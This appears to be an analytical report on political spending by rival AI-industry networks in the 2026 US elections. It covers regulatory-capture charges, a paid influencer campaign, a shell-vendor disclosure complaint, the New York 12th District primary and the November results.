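On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, in which a company or industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Public First did not yet exist, so Sacks was attacking Anthropic's lobbying and public warnings, but opponents have since used the charge against Anthropic's political giving too.

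Jon Decker, who runs the advocacy group American Commitment, argued in the Washington Examiner's *Don't let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026) that young industries resist regulation until their leading firms grow large and see that rules can keep competitors out. He cited Anthropic's support for new liability costs, disclosure laws and limits on chip exports. Nathan Leamer of Build American AI makes a similar argument.

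Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei also rejected the attack, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Anthropic gave a fuller reply with its February donation, saying that effective rules would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself and that transparency requirements should apply only to developers of the most powerful models.

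The text of the laws is reasonably good evidence against the claim about startups. The FRONTIER Act's duty to publish a safety framework and the state laws on frontier safety apply only to large developers, so they create no barrier for small companies that owe nothing under them. Decker names no startup that these laws have burdened.

Anthropic could still gain an advantage over companies of its own size. If a law requires tests and reports that Anthropic already produces, complying costs it little, while a rival that has skipped them must build the whole process. But this would also happen under a good law, since safety rules cost careless companies more. To show capture, critics would need evidence that Anthropic sought requirements that hurt competitors without making anyone safer. The best place to look would be its private comments on draft bills. Once the state laws have been in force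 for a few years, the costs developers report would show whether the rules kept competitors out.

Export controls fit the charge better. Anthropic defends them on grounds of national security, but they also deprive its Chinese competitors of chips. Its July statement is evidence against the charge, because in it Anthropic called for civil penalties and a government power to slow or block the release of dangerous models. These measures would heavily affect Anthropic, which makes some of the most capable models. But endorsing such a power in general terms is easy. A better test would be whether the company still supports it when Congress is about to vote on a specific bill.

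The charge bears more on Anthropic's motives than on whether its proposals are good. Leading the Future's largest donor, Andreessen Horowitz, invests heavily in AI companies and has an equally clear interest in light regulation.

### Build American AI's paid influencers

In May 2026 WIRED reported that Build American AI was paying social media influencers to promote American AI and warn that China's progress threatened the United States. The offers reached $5,000 a video, and the group supplied sample scripts about China. Some of the posts did not name the group as the funder. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* adds that the campaign encouraged influencers to discuss risks to jobs, data privacy and national security.

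The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, condemned the campaign on 4 May. Its director, Sacha Haworth, called the campaign a sign of "Big Tech's disdain for everyday people" in the group's statement, *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). The statement noted that a Republican operative answered WIRED's request for comment, even though the campaign sought influencers with left-leaning audiences. It also cited research by The Midas Project, another watchdog, that linked Leading the Future to a fake news site where AI bots posed as reporters.

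The most direct criticism of Build American AI itself, rather than of its parent super PAC or of preemption, concerns its influencer campaign. The group had made the same argument about China under its own name, but viewers of the influencers' posts heard it from someone they followed for other reasons and could not tell that a group lobbying Congress had paid for it.

### The Delaware companies

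The super PACs in Leading the Future's network disclose their donors, but there is a legal dispute over the companies they pay. The network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to an Intercept investigation summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). American Mission, the Republican affiliate, had paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group since December 2025. Think Big, the Democratic affiliate, had paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants. The payments covered services ranging from ad production to consulting.

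The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog on money in politics, had complained to the FEC about the arrangement on 5 May, when the sums were much smaller. Federal law requires political committees to report whom they pay and for what. The group's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) alleged that both companies were shells the super PACs were using to hide the firms that did the work.

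Its evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. Both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began spending millions on advertisements. Each received more than 94% of its super PAC's spending, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. Bloomberg's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that their official addresses are mail centres. The Campaign Legal Center finds it inconceivable that such new and obscure companies could provide so many services themselves.

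It suggests two reasons for hiding the real vendors. Consultants might not want the public to know they worked against AI regulation. They might also fear losing clients, because politicians expect consultants to serve only one party and Leading the Future works with both.

Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal. The case depends on whether the two companies manage the work as genuine contractors or merely pass payments along, which their contracts and bank records would show. The FEC could demand those records, but in October it lacked the quorum needed to act on complaints. The practice extends beyond AI money. The Campaign Legal Center filed similar complaints against Lead Left, a super PAC active in Democratic primaries, and against the campaign of Brandon Herrera, a congressional candidate in Texas.

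### Undisclosed donors on both sides

Public First's super PACs hide more about where their money came from. If Public First Action kept to Anthropic's restriction, the $24.3 million it sent them came from unnamed donors. Donors who gave directly to the super PACs, whose names are public, account for about $4.3 million on Citation Needed's list. More than 80% of the money therefore came from people or organisations that voters could not identify.

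In April, when the amount was only $5.5 million, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* had called it ironic that a group campaigning for transparency from AI companies kept its own donors anonymous. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 under his own name, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is common in Washington, but Build American AI could use the same defence.

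Later filings indicate that at least $38 million of Build American AI's $50 million must have come from donors it does not name. Leading the Future's main super PAC had spent about $52 million by early November, by Koltai's count, and $40 million of that went to Think Big and American Mission, so it could have given Build American AI at most $12 million. Public First Action had raised at least $55 million from unnamed donors by the end of June, excluding Anthropic's first gift and the individual gifts to its super PACs.

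The hidden sums are therefore similar, but the two nonprofits spend them differently. Build American AI uses its money to influence opinion and legislation, and in April Transformer found no sign that it was funding super PACs. Public First Action does that work too, but it also pays for advertisements that tell people how to vote, and campaign finance law normally requires disclosure for such advertisements. By this measure, Leading the Future's election spending is more transparent than Public First Action's.

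Leading the Future has a similar problem with contractor money. Transformer reported that Perplexity, a government contractor, gave the super PAC $100,000 through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI. That is far less than Anthropic's $40 million, but it went to a committee that exists to influence elections, while Anthropic barred its gifts from being used for that purpose.

Both networks also kept AI out of many of their advertisements. Koltai, who analysed more than 300 online video campaigns, found that each network ran some that praised Republicans for supporting Trump and others that praised Democrats for opposing him. In Texas, for example, Defending Our Values promoted the Republican Carlos De La Cruz while Jobs and Democracy promoted the Democrat Colin Allred, and neither advertisement mentioned AI.

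The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) applies one standard to both sides. It counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, names both OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that such spending drowns out ordinary voters. It describes all the money as part of an effort to elect sympathetic candidates, which overlooks the restriction on Anthropic's gifts. But its main proposals, fuller disclosure and an end to unlimited election spending by corporations and billionaires, would constrain both networks.

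## The New York primary and the November results (November 2025 to November 2026)

In November 2025 Leading the Future named Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a Democratic state assemblymember who had co-authored the RAISE Act, was running for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. The race became the first large test of whether the crypto industry's method would also work for AI.

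### The contest in New York's 12th District

Bores used Leading the Future's attack on him to raise money and attract attention. In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, Piper (2026) wrote that Bores gained support after the attack and argued that the crypto playbook does not work for AI. Leading the Future supported the RAISE Act after Governor Hochul had weakened it, but its Democratic affiliate, Think Big, still spent more than $8 million against Bores, who had co-written the act.

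The Public First network backed Bores and outspent its rival by almost two to one. Outside spending by all groups passed $40 million, making this the most expensive House primary of the cycle, according to Sataua (2026) in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

Bores lost the primary on 23 June, the day after Piper's article appeared. Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, won with 39% of the vote. Fortune (2026) reported that he addressed "the two big AI companies" in his victory speech, saying "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Neither company had officially paid for any of the super PACs' spending, although executives at both had given to the super PACs as individuals.

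### Why the spending totals differ

Published figures for spending on the race range from $21.3 million to $27 million. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which compiles federal filings by candidate, lists $8.2 million from Think Big against Bores and $15.0 million from Public First's committees for him up to 11 November, a total of about $23 million. Sataua's figures are almost the same.

Fortune's $27 million is higher because it covers every super PAC that favoured AI safety, not only Public First's. Fortune put their combined spending for Bores at $19 million, so other groups must have supplied about $4 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, gives the lowest total, $21.3 million for the two networks alone. It appeared long after the primary, so later spending cannot explain why its total is nearly $2 million below the filings. Sledge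 may have used a narrower definition of spending or an earlier version of the reports. In every total, Bores's AI allies spent about twice as much as his AI opponents.

### What the money bought

Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose, and he did, but it is unclear whether its spending caused the defeat. Bores started well back in the field and finished second. The attacks may have raised his profile, as Piper argued, or Public First's $15 million may have raised it. Groups outside the AI fight also spent roughly $13 million or more, and with so many large spenders, this one race cannot show what any of them achieved.

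The policy gain for Leading the Future was small. The district's next member of Congress will be a supporter of AI safety who has publicly promised to ignore the industry. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's report. As the losing candidate, he had an obvious reason to look for a benefit, but Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also found that candidates who wanted AI safety rules were "far from silenced" by the primaries, and that the industry's spending had made AI more visible to voters.

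Public First's spending on the race is harder to justify than Leading the Future's. It spent about $15 million supporting Bores, 56% of what it spent on candidates during the whole cycle ($26.8 million), and he lost. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, 23% of its $36.0 million, and divided the rest among about 50 other candidates. Its spending cannot be shown to have caused his defeat.

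Public First's presence changed what other politicians could learn from the race. Fairshake could frighten legislators in 2024 because its targets had no comparably rich defender on crypto. A legislator who sponsors an AI safety law now has reason to expect a powerful ally as well as a powerful opponent. That weakens the threat, although some legislators will still prefer to avoid a fight in which two outside networks spend $23 million campaigning for and against them.

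### The autumn change of approach

The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, by Sledge's count, and then largely withdrew from the races that would decide control of Congress. By late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending, roughly $3 million, had gone to contested general-election races, which Sledge identified from independent ratings. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, mostly in safe seats, and its network still held $34 million in cash.

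Leading the Future had said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife would give a second $25 million in 2026. But in June Brockman told OpenAI staff in a message that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become inside the company. The New York Times obtained the message and published it in September. Ten days before Brockman's message, OpenAI had published a statement saying that no outside political group spoke for it (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). In July some OpenAI employees announced that they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, an opposing super PAC.

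Brockman's message was about trouble within OpenAI, so it does not show that he thought the spending had failed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. A few days earlier, Dayen (2026) had reported in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* that the industry's richest donors were holding back because their money might hurt candidates more than it helped them.

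Democratic campaigns gave them grounds for that worry. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which paid advertising used what it calls tech accountability messages. In North Carolina's 1st District, one advertisement attacked the Republican, Laurie Buckhout, for having the support of an AI super PAC. The group found only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Its category is broad and includes attacks on Elon Musk, data centres and tax breaks for technology companies, and the group itself campaigns against those companies. It argues that so many campaigns would not have chosen the message without testing it first. That is a fair reason to think the message polled well, but it does not show how many votes the message changed.

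Build American AI had meanwhile turned to data centres, and Axios reported in August that it was advertising in favour of them in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The group does not back candidates, so its advertisements gave Democrats no endorsement to use against a Republican. But data centres were unpopular. On 3 November voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures across the country, Stan reports. Opponents tend to force votes where they expect to win, so the results do not represent opinion across the country, and they do not show whether the advertising in those three states worked. Still, such a lopsided result suggests that the industry had many voters left to persuade.

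### The November results

Democrats won control of both chambers. The table gives the results of five prominent bets, with vote shares from Sataua's count on 4 November. The spending figures cover the whole cycle, including primaries. Darline Graham's comes from PaidForPolitics, and the others come from Sataua.

| Network | Candidate | Spending in support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Darline Graham (R), South Carolina Senate | $2.3 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
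| Leading the Future | Aaron Flint (R), Montana 1st District | $590,428 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (D), Florida 25th District | $259,574 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Public First | Pete Ricketts (R), Nebraska Senate | $274,485 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Public First | Scott Singer (R), Florida 25th District | $857,426 | Lost, 46.4% to 51.5% |

Many reports give a larger figure for Graham. Sataua puts AI spending on her behalf at $4.8 million and calls it the industry's biggest bet on a competitive general-election race. About half came from Building the Future, a separate super PAC that promotes data centres. Stan describes both Building the Future and American Mission as linked to Leading the Future, but the filings show only $2.3 million from American Mission, Leading the Future's affiliate. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline".

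The Associated Press had not called the Montana race by the morning after the election, but Flint conceded to the Democrat, Sam Forstag.

In Florida the two networks backed opposing candidates. Public First's Republican arm spent more than three times as much on Singer as Think Big spent on Moskowitz, the sitting congressman, but Singer lost. Public First's own money contributed little to its success in Nebraska. It spent that money during Ricketts's primary, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), and Fairshake later spent $13.5 million against his opponent, the independent Dan Osborn.

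White lists other races that make both records more mixed. Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, who lost his seat. It also spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques in a Republican primary in Alabama. Marques won the nomination but lost in November, even though the state had redrawn the district to favour his party. In North Carolina, Buckhout also won her primary, on which Leading the Future spent $509,000. The Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her, and she lost in November to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis.

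Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, backed several losing candidates whose defeats readers could easily attribute to Leading the Future. It spent just over $1 million for Mike Rogers in Michigan and $810,000 for Senator Susan Collins in Maine, both of whom lost. White counts this spending as AI money, but the group belongs to neither network.

### Win rates and competitive races

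A Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White tested the claim by separating races by how close they were expected to be. *Election results* explains that her tracker treats a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning to one party. In the remaining races, she asks whether the money helped the favourite or the underdog.

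By this method, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, so the safe races account for its high win rate. It spent about half of its $154.5 million backing candidates who lost.

The crypto industry's most expensive failure was in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate in 2026 despite the $64 million it spent to stop him. The industry had spent less against him in 2024, when he lost. The political climate changed far more than the spending between the two races. Trump carried Ohio easily in 2024, while 2026 was a good year for Democrats. This suggests that Fairshake overstated its role in Brown's 2024 defeat, though the comparison is not exact because he faced different opponents.

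AI committees had less at stake in competitive races than White's figures suggest. She found that crypto and AI committees lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning of 4 November, after spending $74.7 million on the losing side. Of that, $64 million was crypto money spent in Ohio.

PaidForPolitics reports that in general-election races with a result by mid-November, 69% of Leading the Future's $6.8 million backed the winner, as did 77% of Public First's $1.1 million. These rates are unimpressive given Sledge's finding that very little AI money went to contested races. A network that spends mainly on safe seats should do better than 69%, and Leading the Future fell short largely because it spent heavily to support Graham. Public First spent so little that one more loss the size of Singer's would have sharply lowered its rate.

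Spending seems to have been more effective in primaries. Crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it backed winners. Most primary voters cannot choose by party label, so advertising can influence them more. The AI networks' decision to spend most of their money before the summer was therefore reasonable, even though the season's largest single bet went badly for Public First.

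### Competing explanations

Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future did lose its biggest bet in a competitive race, but Public First lost some of its bets too. If voters had been punishing candidates for ties to the industry, the Republicans Public First supported should have done noticeably better than those Leading the Future supported.

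They did not do much better. The two networks supported six Republicans in the races described above, and only Ricketts won. Both Democrats they supported, Moskowitz and Evans's challenger Manny Rutinel, won with help from opposite sides of the AI dispute. Eight candidates are too few to prove much, and many of the networks' advertisements never mentioned AI, but a candidate's party predicted the result much better than which network supported the candidate.

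Democrats had a very good year. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, notes that the national climate was a little more than four points better for them than public information had suggested. Graham lost by 4.4 points. A surprise of that size could have decided her race even if voters' views on AI had no effect, and it would have upset the plans of any donor who relied on the polls.

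Anger over data centres was part of the Democrats' good year, so the two explanations overlap. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concludes that this anger helped them win. South Carolina is the most likely place for AI money to have backfired, since Andrews turned the issue into an insult and a pro-data-centre group was one of Graham's main supporters. Even there, nobody can say how the race would have gone without the money. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen criticised the companies behind the super PACs, telling Sledge that they had underestimated how much the public despised the spread of data centres. The ballot measures support his view of the public's mood, but they cannot show that it made any particular candidate lose.

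Leading the Future had a mixed year by the aims in its launch statement. It had promised to oppose candidates who rejected its agenda and to elect allies. Bores lost, but so did the network's allies in most of the close races where it tried to elect them. The network spent about $10 million on the general election and had just over $20 million left, according to WIRED figures cited by Stan. Fairshake had come out of 2024 with more than three times that much left and a reputation for ending political careers.
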